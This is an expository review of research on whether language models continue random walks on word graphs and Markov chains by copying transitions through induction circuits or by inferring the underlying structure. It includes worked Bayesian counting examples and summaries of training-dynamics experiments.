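# Graphs and Markov chains learned in context: do language models infer the structure or copy transitions?

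## Two ways to continue a random walk: copying transitions and inferring the graph

In-context learning is a change in a language model's predictions that comes from the text in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, if a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will usually produce the French translation of the fourth.

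One way to study in-context learning is to use a prompt in which the order of the words has nothing to do with their ordinary meanings. An experimenter arranges unrelated words in an invented network, takes a random walk through it, and gives the model the words in the order visited. After several hundred words, the model mostly predicts words that could come next in the walk. It may have inferred the network's structure, or it may only be copying what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. These two explanations have proved hard to tell apart, and much of the research on such tasks is a dispute over which is right.

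### Tokens, transformers and walks on graphs

A language model processes text as pieces called tokens and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The experiments on word networks mostly use common words that are each a single token, so "word" and "token" are interchangeable here. The models are transformers, which process tokens through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the openly available model used in many of these experiments).

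Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of a transformer's insides that later work relies on. At each token position there is one long vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output back to it, and after the last layer the model turns the vector into scores for the next token. Most layers contain two kinds of component. An MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions, and it does so in three steps:

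1. At the current position *t* the head computes a query vector *q*, and at each position *s* up to and including *t* it computes a key vector *k*.
2. The better a key matches the query (the larger the product *q*·*k*), the more weight the head gives to that position. The weights add up to one.
3. The head takes the weighted average of what it reads from those positions, transforms it linearly, and adds it to the residual stream at *t*.

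So the keys and queries settle where the information comes from, and a separate set of weights settles what the head carries over.

The networks of words are graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them, and two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours. A random walk starts at some node and at every step moves to a neighbour of the current node. If node *i* has *d* neighbours, the walk moves from *i* to each of them with probability 1/*d*. A random walk is a simple example of a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A transition, or bigram, is an ordered pair of consecutive tokens, such as "apple bird".

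Residual stream vectors have thousands of entries, too many to plot directly, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to visualize them. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions preserves as much of the variation as a two-dimensional projection can.

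*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines these elements in a task called graph tracing. In its best-known version, sixteen words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" are placed at random on a 4×4 grid, and edges join horizontal and vertical neighbours. Llama traces this grid well after enough context, and its activations come to resemble the grid.

### The induction circuit

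The repeating explanation has a well-known mechanism behind it, which Elhage and colleagues found by analyzing very small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a walk begins "apple bird milk bird apple" and the model has to predict the sixth word.

An early-layer head, called the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information from there. The residual stream at position 2 then contains "bird" and a trace of the preceding word, "apple". Position 3 contains "milk" with a trace of "bird", and position 4 contains "bird" with a trace of "milk".

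A head in a later layer, the induction head, then works at position 5, where the current word is "apple". Its query matches keys that encode "apple" as the preceding word. Position 2 has such a key, but position 4, which also holds "bird", does not, because the word before it is "milk". The induction head therefore attends to position 2 and copies the word there, which raises the probability of "bird". If the walk continues with "house apple", the query at the new "apple" matches two positions, one holding "bird" and one holding "house", and the head can divide its attention between them.

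The circuit needs two layers because a first-layer head's weight on an earlier position depends on the token at that position, the current token, and perhaps the distance between them, but not on the token just before that position. An earlier head has to write that information into the residual stream before a later head can use it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether this small circuit accounts for most in-context learning in models of any size. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's predicted probability. They wrote this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion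 training tokens. Over the same period, the models' advantage in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is a unit of prediction loss). One-layer models did not form induction heads or show this improvement.

That is a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each position's key could include the key of the position before. This replaces the previous-token head, and one-layer models with the change did learn in context. They also removed individual heads from small trained models, a procedure called ablation. Without its induction heads, a small attention-only model lost almost all of its in-context learning. They did not ablate their largest models, and they rated the evidence for those as correlational.

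Later evidence from other models is more mixed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that ablating the single strongest induction head significantly impaired copying in three small open models but had a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but that they still retrieve tokens by matching repeated subsequences. So a model like Llama probably has induction heads, but how much they contribute to a given task has to be measured.

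The circuit can also use more than one earlier instance. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that transformers trained on random Markov chains learn to count transitions.

### Where the two accounts agree

On the transition-copying account, the model predicts the next word of a walk by recalling what followed the current word earlier in the context. Arditi (2026) defends this account for the grid task in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. On the structure-inference account, the model forms a representation of the whole graph and predicts from that. Park and colleagues interpret their results this way. They considered copying, which they called the "memorization solution", but concluded that it could not explain the way Llama's accuracy rises. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared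 the two accounts directly in *Belief or Circuitry?* and found some support for both.

Both accounts predict valid answers for transitions the model has already seen. By the end of the walk in the standard task, the model has seen almost every transition, so the task does little to distinguish the two accounts.

The 4×4 grid has four corner words with two neighbours each, eight words along the sides with three, and four inner words with four. That makes 8 + 24 + 16 = 48 directed transitions, two for each of the 24 edges. In the long run, a random walk makes *d*/48 of its visits to a word with *d* neighbours, and it moves from there to each neighbour with probability 1/*d*. Every transition therefore gets the same share of the steps, *d*/48 × 1/*d* = 1/48. A walk of 1,400 tokens has 1,399 steps, so it crosses each transition about 29 times on average.

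By the end of the walk, a model that only recalls earlier transitions has about 29 examples of each one to draw on. As Arditi points out, every successor it recalls is valid, because the walk only moves between neighbours.

Rule-following accuracy, the usual score, is the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours of the current word, however it divides that probability among them. A model that has seen "apple bird" once and puts all its probability on "bird" at the next "apple" scores 100% at that step, even if it has no information about apple's other neighbours. Copying can therefore score well long before the walk has covered all 48 transitions, because it needs only one earlier visit to the current word, and even a corner word comes up about once in 24 steps.

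Chance accuracy is much lower. A model that knows only which sixteen words are in use, and spreads its probability evenly over them, scores *d*/16 at a word with *d* neighbours. The average number of neighbours is 48/16 = 3, so chance accuracy is 3/16, or 18.75%. (Weighting the words by how often the walk visits them gives 19.8%, because inner words have more neighbours and also come up more often.) A model that scores far above this has learned something about which words follow which, but it could have done so by copying transitions.

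In principle, copying and inferring the graph give different predictions even on familiar transitions. A model that copies by averaging over past occurrences would give each neighbour a probability proportional to its count so far, while a model that had inferred the rule of the walk would give all neighbours the same probability. These probabilities can differ widely early in the walk. But with 29 crossings on average, the counts at an inner word typically differ from that average by only about five, and rule-following accuracy doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among the neighbours.

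### Where they part

Transitions that the model has never seen are a better test. An induction circuit that matches exact words has no earlier occurrence to retrieve, so it gives the right word no advantage over a wrong one. A model that represents the graph might still favor the right word. In the mildest case, the walk has gone from "apple" to "bird" but never from "bird" to "apple". Edges in these graphs run both ways, so a model that represents the edge should give "apple" some probability after "bird", whereas the circuit retrieves only words that have already followed "bird".

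An edge that the walk has never crossed in either direction is a harder case, because the structure-inference account makes a less definite prediction about it. A grid with one edge missing is also a valid graph, so if the walk has covered the neighbourhood without using that edge, it may be reasonable to infer that the edge doesn't exist. A model inferring the structure would predict the unseen transition only if its inference favoured regular graphs. Success on such transitions is therefore strong evidence against exact copying, but failure is much weaker evidence against structure inference. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used this contrast by scoring edges present in the context separately from those absent from it.

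In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the nodes of a 4×4 grid by having each node stand for four words. Every visit to a node in a random walk produces one of its four words at random. The 48 transitions between nodes become 48 × 16 = 768 transitions between words, each of which appears fewer than three times on average in a context of 2,048 tokens. A model that copies exact transitions therefore has few examples to copy, and none for word pairs that the experimenters deliberately withhold. A model that had inferred the hidden nodes could combine evidence from all the words in a node. If "dog" and "cat" belonged to one node and "bread" had followed "dog", the model could expect "bread" after "cat" without having seen that pair.

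Finally, an experimenter can ask about something other than the next word. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two places below it on the grid, and then gave the model a new word to map. Two such words are never adjacent in a walk, so the model can't find the answer by recalling a transition. When the rule is one place down, guessing among transitions from the walk already gets about 30% on a grid. A model that has inferred the graph has the information it needs, but may not be able to use it. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" for a given context if it can be decoded from the activations but plays no causal part in the model's response. Failure on the new question could mean that the model has no representation of the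 graph, or that its representation is inert.

Finding a graph inside the model would not settle the question, because the accounts' defenders disagree about what copying would look like there. Kowalyshyn and colleagues hold that if induction were sufficient, no coherent graph structure should appear in the residual stream. Arditi argues that previous-token heads would produce a graph-like picture by themselves, because in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one.

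### Mechanisms in between

A model could also continue the walk by copying loosely, which requires neither exact matches nor a full map of the graph. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that follow the pattern [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. In a 40-layer model, one head that passed their test for induction heads also helped with translation: from a word in one language, it attended to the word after its counterpart in another. Hosseini and colleagues gave each node four words of similar meaning, animals for one and foods for another. In their design, a model that had seen "bread" follow "dog" could use loose matching to predict "bread" after "cat" without representing a hidden node.

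Similarity could also come from the walk itself. Two words at diagonally opposite corners of a grid square share two neighbours. If this made their activations alike, and the model copied successors from one to the other, it would sometimes predict a valid transition that it had never seen. It would also sometimes propose words three steps away, because an inner word has other neighbours that far from its diagonal partner. A model with an accurate map would not make this mistake, so telling loose copying from a map requires checking which wrong words gain probability as well as whether the right one does.

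## Transformers trained on random Markov chains learn to count transitions

Llama and similar models were trained on text containing so many kinds of pattern that it is hard to predict how they will continue a random walk. Edelman and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small transformers from scratch only on random Markov chains. A short formula gives the best possible prediction at every step of such a chain, so they could compare the model's predictions with the formula's throughout training.

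### Every sequence comes from a new chain

A Markov chain with *k* states has a transition matrix, a table with one row per state. The row for state A lists the probabilities of moving from A to each state (including A itself), which add up to one. For every training sequence, Edelman and colleagues drew a new matrix at random, drew a first symbol from the chain's long-run distribution, and generated the rest of the sequence from the matrix. Most of their chains had two or three states, and the sequences were 100 symbols long. The model received only the symbols and predicted the next one at every position.

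Each matrix produces only one sequence, so storing particular transitions in the weights doesn't help the model predict other sequences. The only useful thing to learn is how to estimate the transition probabilities from the context.

They drew each row of the matrix independently from a flat Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution that gives every possible list of probabilities the same density. For example, a row of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) has the same density as a row of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). This distribution is the prior, which is what an ideal predictor would assume about the chain before reading any of the sequence.

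The transformers had two attention layers with one head each, and no MLPs. In the first version of the experiments, Edelman and colleagues used a residual stream with 16 entries.

### The best prediction is a smoothed count

Suppose there are three states and the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. The current symbol is A, so an ideal predictor needs A's row of the matrix, the three unknown probabilities *p*(A), *p*(B) and *p*(C). The chain has left A three times, going to B, then C, then B. For any given row, the probability of these moves is *p*(B) × *p*(C) × *p*(B) = *p*(B)²*p*(C).

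By Bayes' rule, a row's plausibility given the sequence is proportional to its prior density times this probability. The prior density is the same for all rows, so the plausibility is proportional to *p*(B)²*p*(C). The moves out of B and C don't affect it, because the prior treats the rows as independent.

The predicted probability of B is the average of *p*(B) over all possible rows, weighted by plausibility:

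∫ *p*(B)³*p*(C) ÷ ∫ *p*(B)²*p*(C)

A standard formula gives the integral over all rows as *a*! *b*! *c*! / (*a* + *b* + *c* + 2)!, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the exponents on *p*(A), *p*(B) and *p*(C). The top integral is therefore 3! × 1! / 6! = 1/120, and the bottom one is 2! × 1! / 5! = 1/60. The predicted probability of B is the ratio of the two, 1/2.

The same steps work for any sequence. Write *n*(A→B) for the number of times B has followed A, and *n*(A) for the total number of moves out of A. One more factor of *p*(B) multiplies the numerator of the integral by *n*(A→B) + 1 and its denominator by *n*(A) + *k*, so

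P(next is B, given that the current symbol is A) = (*n*(A→B) + 1) / (*n*(A) + *k*)

This is the frequency with which B has followed A, smoothed as if every possible transition had occurred one extra time. In the example, it gives A, B and C the probabilities 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. A has never followed A, but three observations are too few to rule out that transition.

A cruder predictor counts the symbols and ignores their order. The sequence has four As, two Bs and one C, so the same smoothing gives them probabilities of 5/10, 3/10 and 2/10.

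| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Symbol counts | 5/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Transition counts | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

So symbol counting makes A the most likely next symbol, and transition counting makes it the least likely.

Neither formula is quite exact for this task. The ideal predictor that ignores order depends on how long-run symbol frequencies vary across random chains, and Edelman and colleagues note that this has no simple formula. The first symbol is drawn from the chain's long-run distribution, so it carries a little information about the whole matrix, which the transition formula ignores. This information and the smoothing both matter less as the sequence grows. With three states, a sequence of 100 symbols contains 33 moves out of each state on average, so the three imaginary observations make up only about 8% of each state's total.

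### How two attention layers compute the count

An induction circuit that copied the successor of a single earlier occurrence of the current state would not produce these probabilities, but one that averages the successors of all earlier occurrences comes close. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head. They proved that two layers with one head each are enough to implement it, and in the first version they wrote out the weights.

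The residual stream in this construction has three blocks of *k* entries. The first block stores the symbol at that position, with a 1 in the entry for that symbol and 0 in the others. The other two blocks start out empty, and the heads fill them:

1. The first head, a previous-token head, copies the preceding symbol into the second block.
2. The second head compares the current symbol with the second block at every position. A match gets a large score and everything else gets zero, so the head divides its attention equally among the matches.
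3. It averages the symbols at the matching positions and writes the average into the third block.

For the example, the second head's attention from position 7 looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Preceding symbol | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Attention from position 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

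The third block then contains 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, which are the plain frequencies without smoothing.

The last step is inexact. The model turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one, so the right scores would be the logarithms of the probabilities. A network with no MLPs can only scale and shift the frequencies, but Edelman and colleagues report that this linear approximation can still get close to the optimal loss. In the example, multiplying the frequencies by 1.65 gives A, B and C probabilities of 17%, 52% and 30%, compared with the optimal 17%, 50% and 33%. No single multiplier will do as well in every context, but exponentiation does add some smoothing because it never outputs zero.

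### The model counts symbols before it counts transitions

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. To see what the transformers learned, Edelman and colleagues tracked them over roughly 125,000 training sequences and measured how far the models' predictions were from each of the three strategies in the first table. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more.

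At first the model predicts all symbols with equal probability. Its loss soon falls, and its predictions become very similar to those of symbol counting. The loss then hardly improves for a long time before falling rapidly again, close to the optimum, as the predictions shift from symbol counting to transition counting. When Edelman and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds, every run followed this pattern, though the timing of the drops varied.

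The attention patterns changed at the same points. By the end of training, the first layer had a previous-token head and the second had an induction head. The model can move information between positions only through these two heads, so their patterns are good evidence that it uses the circuit.

A one-layer model never made the second drop, even with ten times as much training. One layer could perform the task in principle, but *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that it would need an exponentially larger hidden dimension than a two-layer model.

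To understand the long plateau, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with only two sets of weights. A vector *v* determines how far back the first layer looks, and a matrix *W* determines which symbols the second layer treats as matching. Transition counting requires *v* to pick out the previous position and *W* to match each symbol with itself. Symbol counting is easier because *v* can stay at its starting value as long as *W* treats all symbols alike.

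Training starts with both sets of weights at zero. While *W* is zero, the output is the same whichever earlier symbol the first layer fetches, so the gradient for *v* is zero. The first training step therefore changes only *W*, which becomes a mixture of matching each symbol with itself and treating all symbols alike. Once *W* has begun to match symbols, looking back exactly one position reduces the loss, and the second step moves *v* most strongly toward doing so. The second step has to be much larger than the first, which is consistent with the long wait in real training.

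The theory covers only two steps in a toy model, far less than a full training run, but it correctly predicted one unusual detail. Edelman and colleagues derived from an earlier version of the toy model that the first layer should temporarily favour all odd distances (one back, three back, five back and so on), although only one back is useful. They then found the same pattern in the transformers.

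*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a more general reason for the plateaus. It shows that weights implementing a shorter count than the data require, such as symbol counts when transitions matter, are close to a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They get closer to such a point as the weights and the sequence length grow without limit. The gradient near a stationary point is small, so training changes the model very slowly there.

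### Symbol counting delays transition counting

Edelman and colleagues tested whether symbol counting is a useful step towards transition counting or holds the model back, using two special kinds of four-state chain. In the first kind, each column of the transition matrix adds up to one, as each row does (the matrix is "doubly stochastic"). All symbols are then equally common in the long run, so counting them is no better than guessing. In the second kind, all rows of the matrix are identical, so the next symbol doesn't depend on the current one and symbol counting is the best strategy.

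They first trained models only on doubly stochastic chains and tested them on ordinary random ones. The loss fell in a single drop, with no symbol-counting plateau, and the models still formed an induction circuit that worked well on the ordinary chains.

Edelman and colleagues then trained other models on the same doubly stochastic sequences plus some sequences of the second kind, which made up a quarter of the mixture. These models saw more data in total, but on average over ten seeds they needed more doubly stochastic sequences to learn to count transitions. Their final loss was slightly lower. The researchers conclude that the simpler solution is a "stumbling block".

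This is fairly direct evidence that data favouring symbol counts can delay the circuit, but less direct evidence about the original task, where both strategies usually work to some degree on the same chain. When Edelman and colleagues analysed a mixture of the two kinds of chain in the toy model, nearly all the signal in the first training step came from the chains where symbol counting is optimal. That step begins to set up the second layer, so the same data may help at the very beginning and hinder learning afterwards.

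### Chains with a longer memory

In a second-order chain, the next symbol depends on the last two symbols, so the matrix has a row for every pair. The earlier sequence A B A C A B A ends in "B A", which has occurred once before and was followed by C. The smoothed count for a second-order chain gives C a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 3) = 1/2, and A and B 1/4 each. Counting single transitions would have favoured B.

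Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with three heads per layer on second-order chains with three states, using sequences of 200 symbols. Training went through four stages. The models first guessed uniformly, then used symbol counts, then transition counts, and finally counts of what follows each pair of symbols.

Edelman and colleagues found that their models learned nothing beyond transition counts when the first layer had only one head. With more heads, the models did much better, and each head looked back a different distance, one by one position, another by two, and so on. A transformer doesn't always need a separate head for every step of memory, however. In the final version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues note that follow-up work by Nived Rajaraman and colleagues showed one head per layer can be enough if training goes on for long enough.

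Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that a transformer with three layers and one head per layer can represent the count for a chain of any order. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reduces this to two layers for counts without smoothing, using a construction that packs several symbols into a single vector.

At each position, the first head attends to the two preceding symbols with weights in the ratio 3 to 9 and puts the larger weight on the older one. Position 4 comes after B and then A, so it stores 3A + 9B, divided by a constant. Each ordered pair gives a different sum, so the vector records both symbols and their order.

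At position 7, the model needs to find earlier places where the preceding pair was "B A". With weights 1 and 3, the same code represents the pair ending at position 7 as 1A + 3B. This vector points in the same direction as the 3A + 9B stored at position 4, so a head that compares directions can find the match. However, the first head has not computed 1A + 3B. At position 7 it has stored 9A + 3B, the code for positions 5 and 6.

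This construction gets the missing vector from the MLP between the two attention layers, whereas earlier ones used an additional head or layer. The MLP subtracts the oldest symbol (9A) and adds the current one (1A), which leaves 1A + 3B. Because the weights are powers of three, the oldest symbol always has more than two-thirds of the total weight, however long the chain's memory, so the MLP can isolate it with a threshold.

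The second head can now compare 1A + 3B with what the first head stored at each position. The cosine similarity is 1 at position 4, 0.6 at positions 3 and 7, 0.3 at position 5, and 0.1 at position 6. Multiplying these scores by a large constant sends nearly all the attention to position 4, where the symbol is C.

The vectors in this construction do not get longer as the order of the chain increases, although the weights need more precision. So in principle, a two-layer circuit can copy transitions by looking up what followed the last five words, not just the last one.

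The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a circuit. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent succeeds, but the proof covers only first-order chains and a reduced model where most of the weights are already close to ideal. In its experiments, however, a two-layer, one-head transformer trained on third-order chains with two symbols had first-layer attention that increased over the three preceding positions and was zero beyond them, as in the construction. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, also analyse how a transformer with two attention layers learns from higher-order chains.

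A sequence can be too short to estimate a chain's transition probabilities even when the transformer's architecture can count the transitions. With three symbols, a third-order chain has 27 rows of probabilities to estimate, and a sequence of 100 symbols provides fewer than four observations per row on average.

### Why inferring the chain gives the same predictions

Edelman and colleagues describe the task in Bayesian terms, with the training distribution as the prior and the context as the evidence. An ideal Bayesian predictor would average the predictions of every possible transition matrix, weighting each by its plausibility given the sequence. The derivation above shows that this gives the same probabilities as tallying transitions and applying the add-one formula, apart from the small effect of the first symbol. Tests of next-symbol prediction on these chains therefore can't distinguish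 a model that infers the chain from one that only counts transitions. Withholding a transition wouldn't help, because both methods would give it the same probability of 1/(*n*(A) + *k*).

They agree because, when every chain is new, the transition counts hold all the information a sequence gives about its chain. Given a transition matrix, the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how often each transition occurs, so two sequences that match in both give the same evidence about the chain. The rows of the matrix are also independent, so transitions from B give no information about transitions from A, and a predictor that infers the whole matrix has no advantage over one that looks up a single row.

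In graph tracing, knowing the structure helps because edges run both ways. When a walk on the 4×4 grid first reaches "bird", coming from "apple", add-one counting over the sixteen words gives "apple" a probability of 1/16 as the next word. A predictor that uses the fact that the words form a grid gives "apple" at least 1/4, since no word has more than four neighbours.

Looking inside the model wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either, because a structure can be decodable from a model's activations even when the model only looks up one row at a time. In the two-layer construction, the third block contains the estimated row for the current symbol. The model never combines the rows for different symbols, and it doesn't need to. But a researcher who recorded the block at the latest A, B and C could combine the rows to estimate the whole matrix.

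Transition counting is not optimal when the symbols don't fully reveal the state of the chain. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave twelve pretrained language models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state produces a symbol at random. The models' predictions approached the optimum as the context grew, but no single class of algorithm matched those predictions in every setting. Counting can also be suboptimal on ordinary chains if the training data reuse a limited set of them, because a model can then store the chains in its weights and use the context to identify which one generated the sequence.

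## Recognising a familiar Markov chain instead of counting

If a transformer has stored a limited set of Markov chains in its weights and recognises which one it is reading, it can predict transitions that have not appeared in the context.

### An example with two known chains

Suppose half of the training sequences come from chain X and half from chain Y. Both chains start at A. Each table cell gives X's probability and then Y's.

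| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| C | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.05 / 0.45 |

A new sequence begins A B A B A B C, and the model has to predict what follows C. Each move from A to B is nine times as likely under X as under Y. The moves out of B are equally likely under both, so they provide no evidence. After three moves from A to B, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 in favour of X. The best prediction averages the two chains with these weights, so the probability of A after C is

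(729 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 730 ≈ 0.90

C has only just appeared, so the context contains no transition out of it. The smoothed transition count therefore gives each symbol a probability of 1/3. A model that knew the two chains could give A a probability of 0.82 after seeing just one move from A to B.

In this task, A's row identifies the chain, and the chain determines C's row. Withholding a transition can therefore distinguish counting from inferring the chain, which it can't do in Edelman and colleagues' task.

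The same knowledge makes predictions worse when the sequence comes from an unfamiliar chain. A chain with A's row from X and C's row from Y visits C about one and a half times as often as A, so the evidence for Y builds up faster than the evidence for X. In a long context, a model that considers only X and Y puts almost all its probability on Y and gives the move from A to B a probability of 0.1, although the true probability is 0.9. A model that counts transitions gets closer to 0.9 as the context grows.

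### Four strategies

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied which of these strategies a transformer learns. They trained two-layer transformers on 512-symbol sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 random ten-state chains. They then compared the models' predictions with those of four strategies, which use either symbol counts or transition counts, with or without the stored chains.

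The two retrieval strategies weight every training chain by how well it fits the context and then average the chains' predictions. One judges the fit from transitions, as in the calculation above. The other looks only at how often each symbol occurs. In the example, Y visits C 46% of the time in the long run and X only 22%, so a context with three As, three Bs and one C favours X, but only by about 4.6 to 1. The remaining two strategies are the symbol counting and transition counting of the previous section, which ignore the training chains. For the probability of A after C, the four give:

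| Evidence used | Retrieve known chains | Count in the context only |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Transitions | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Park, Lubana and colleagues call the counting strategies "inference", but what this report calls structure inference is closer to their "retrieval", where the model identifies a whole process and predicts from it. They point out that both kinds of strategy are Bayesian, with retrieval starting from a prior limited to the training chains and counting from one that covers all possible chains.

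Two tests helped identify a model's strategy. One shuffled the context, which preserves the symbol counts but destroys the transitions, and measured how much worse the predictions became. The other gave the model sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of freshly generated random chains. If the model only counts, neither set should be closer.

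### Diversity, training time and context length

After 839 training steps, models trained on few chains predicted those chains well and new ones badly. The error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains increased, then dropped abruptly at 64. Above 64 chains, the models predicted new chains almost as well as familiar ones.

More training could reverse this. With 128 chains, an induction circuit formed after about 600 steps, and the error fell on both familiar and new chains. The error on familiar chains then kept falling slowly, while the error on new chains rose again. The model was moving from transition counting to transition retrieval, which predicts the training chains better but takes longer to learn. Researchers call this reversal transience. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) dates it to the point where a model's predictions become closer to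 those of a memorizing predictor than to those of a generalizing one. With 2,048 chains, retrieval had not noticeably appeared when training ended at about 108,000 steps.

Park, Lubana and colleagues tested the model on a context that repeated the sequence 0, 1, 2, which a random chain would almost never produce. In the counting phase, the model continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. Later in training, it produced a different sequence, apparently from the training chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one in three.

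A longer context always improved predictions on familiar chains, but not always on new ones. As the context grows, retrieval converges on the single training chain that fits best. With ten states, even that chain is usually further from a new chain than the average of all the training chains is, so the predictions get worse. A model trained on 32 chains used transition retrieval in short contexts and symbol counts in longer ones, so its error on new chains rose at first and then fell.

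A model can also mix the strategies. Park, Lubana and colleagues fitted each model's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies and found an almost perfect match throughout training. They fitted the weights only on familiar chains, but the weights also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. When they added four arbitrary predictors, these received almost no weight.

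Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. During the counting phase, a model trained on 64 chains had the previous-token and induction patterns described earlier. When retrieval took over, attention in its second layer became nearly uniform, which is better suited to tallying all the transitions in the context than to looking up one symbol's successors. The stored chains seem to be in the MLPs. In a model trained on four chains, the best-matching MLP neurons had outputs closer to rows of the training matrices (a KL divergence of 0.09) than to rows of new matrices (0.17). With 2,048 chains, the difference almost disappeared. Narrowing the MLPs allowed counting to appear with only 32 chains, and widening them prevented it with 64. Apart from these width experiments, the internal evidence is correlational, and the researchers call it preliminary.

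Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found a similar boundary with larger chains. They trained two-layer models of different widths on 1 to 10,000 chains, each with 30 states and a sparse transition matrix. With few chains, the models memorized them and did badly on new ones. With many chains and a residual stream of 32 entries or fewer, the models learned neither the chains nor a general method. When there were enough chains and the residual stream was wide enough, the models abruptly began to estimate new chains from the context, and the induction pattern appeared.

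Lepage and colleagues also prevented memorization with a single training chain by randomly relabeling its states for every sequence. Models trained this way predicted new chains about as well as models trained on a new chain every time. This design is probably the closest of these to graph tracing, where one grid is reused and the words on it change. An ideal predictor would have used the chain's fixed shape and inferred only the labels, but these models evidently learned a method that also works on chains of other shapes, most likely counting.

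### One model can do both

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) provide the missing causal evidence in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They first trained a six-layer transformer on three chains with six symbols. For each chain, they averaged the residual stream vectors over many long sequences and subtracted the overall mean, which gave one "task vector" per chain. The three vectors form a triangle. Early in a sequence, the model's activation lies near the middle, and it moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

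Any point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners. The weights closely tracked the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the three chains, although in the last two layers the triangle explained only 60% and 52% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the model uses the weights, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the activation lying in the triangle's plane with a randomly chosen point. If the model uses them, its output should become the corresponding mixture of the three chains' predictions. The output's KL divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. With the corners mislabelled or rotated, it was between 0.14 and 0.20. So the model represents its uncertainty about which chain produced the sequence, and uses that representation to make predictions.

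They then trained models on three common chains, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare ones, which supplied the rest. With enough rare chains, the models could also predict entirely new ones, and the activations on new chains were almost at right angles to the triangle's plane. Removing the plane from the activations eliminated 132% of what the model had gained from context on the common chains, leaving it worse than with no gain at all, but only 13% of the gain on new chains. Yan and colleagues also searched for a small set of directions outside the plane that mattered for the rare chains. Interfering with these eliminated 99.6% of the gain on new chains and 2% on the common ones. This second test reversed the activations along those directions as well as removing them, which is harsher than removal alone, but doing the same to random directions removed only about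 3% of the gain.

The same model can therefore recognise some chains and estimate others, using largely separate parts of the residual stream. Yan and colleagues also question whether the number of chains causes the shift to estimation. When they added rare chains but kept the amount of data per rare chain constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Most experiments of this kind fix the total amount of training, so adding chains leaves fewer sequences from each, which may be why the model stops memorising them.

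### Learning a family of chains

A model may be able to predict an unseen transition in a chain it was not trained on if the chains in its training data have something in common. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) drew a new chain for every sequence, as Edelman and colleagues did, but made the rows of each chain's transition matrix depend on one another. They compared the transformers with an ideal Bayesian predictor that is given the family of chains but not the particular chain.

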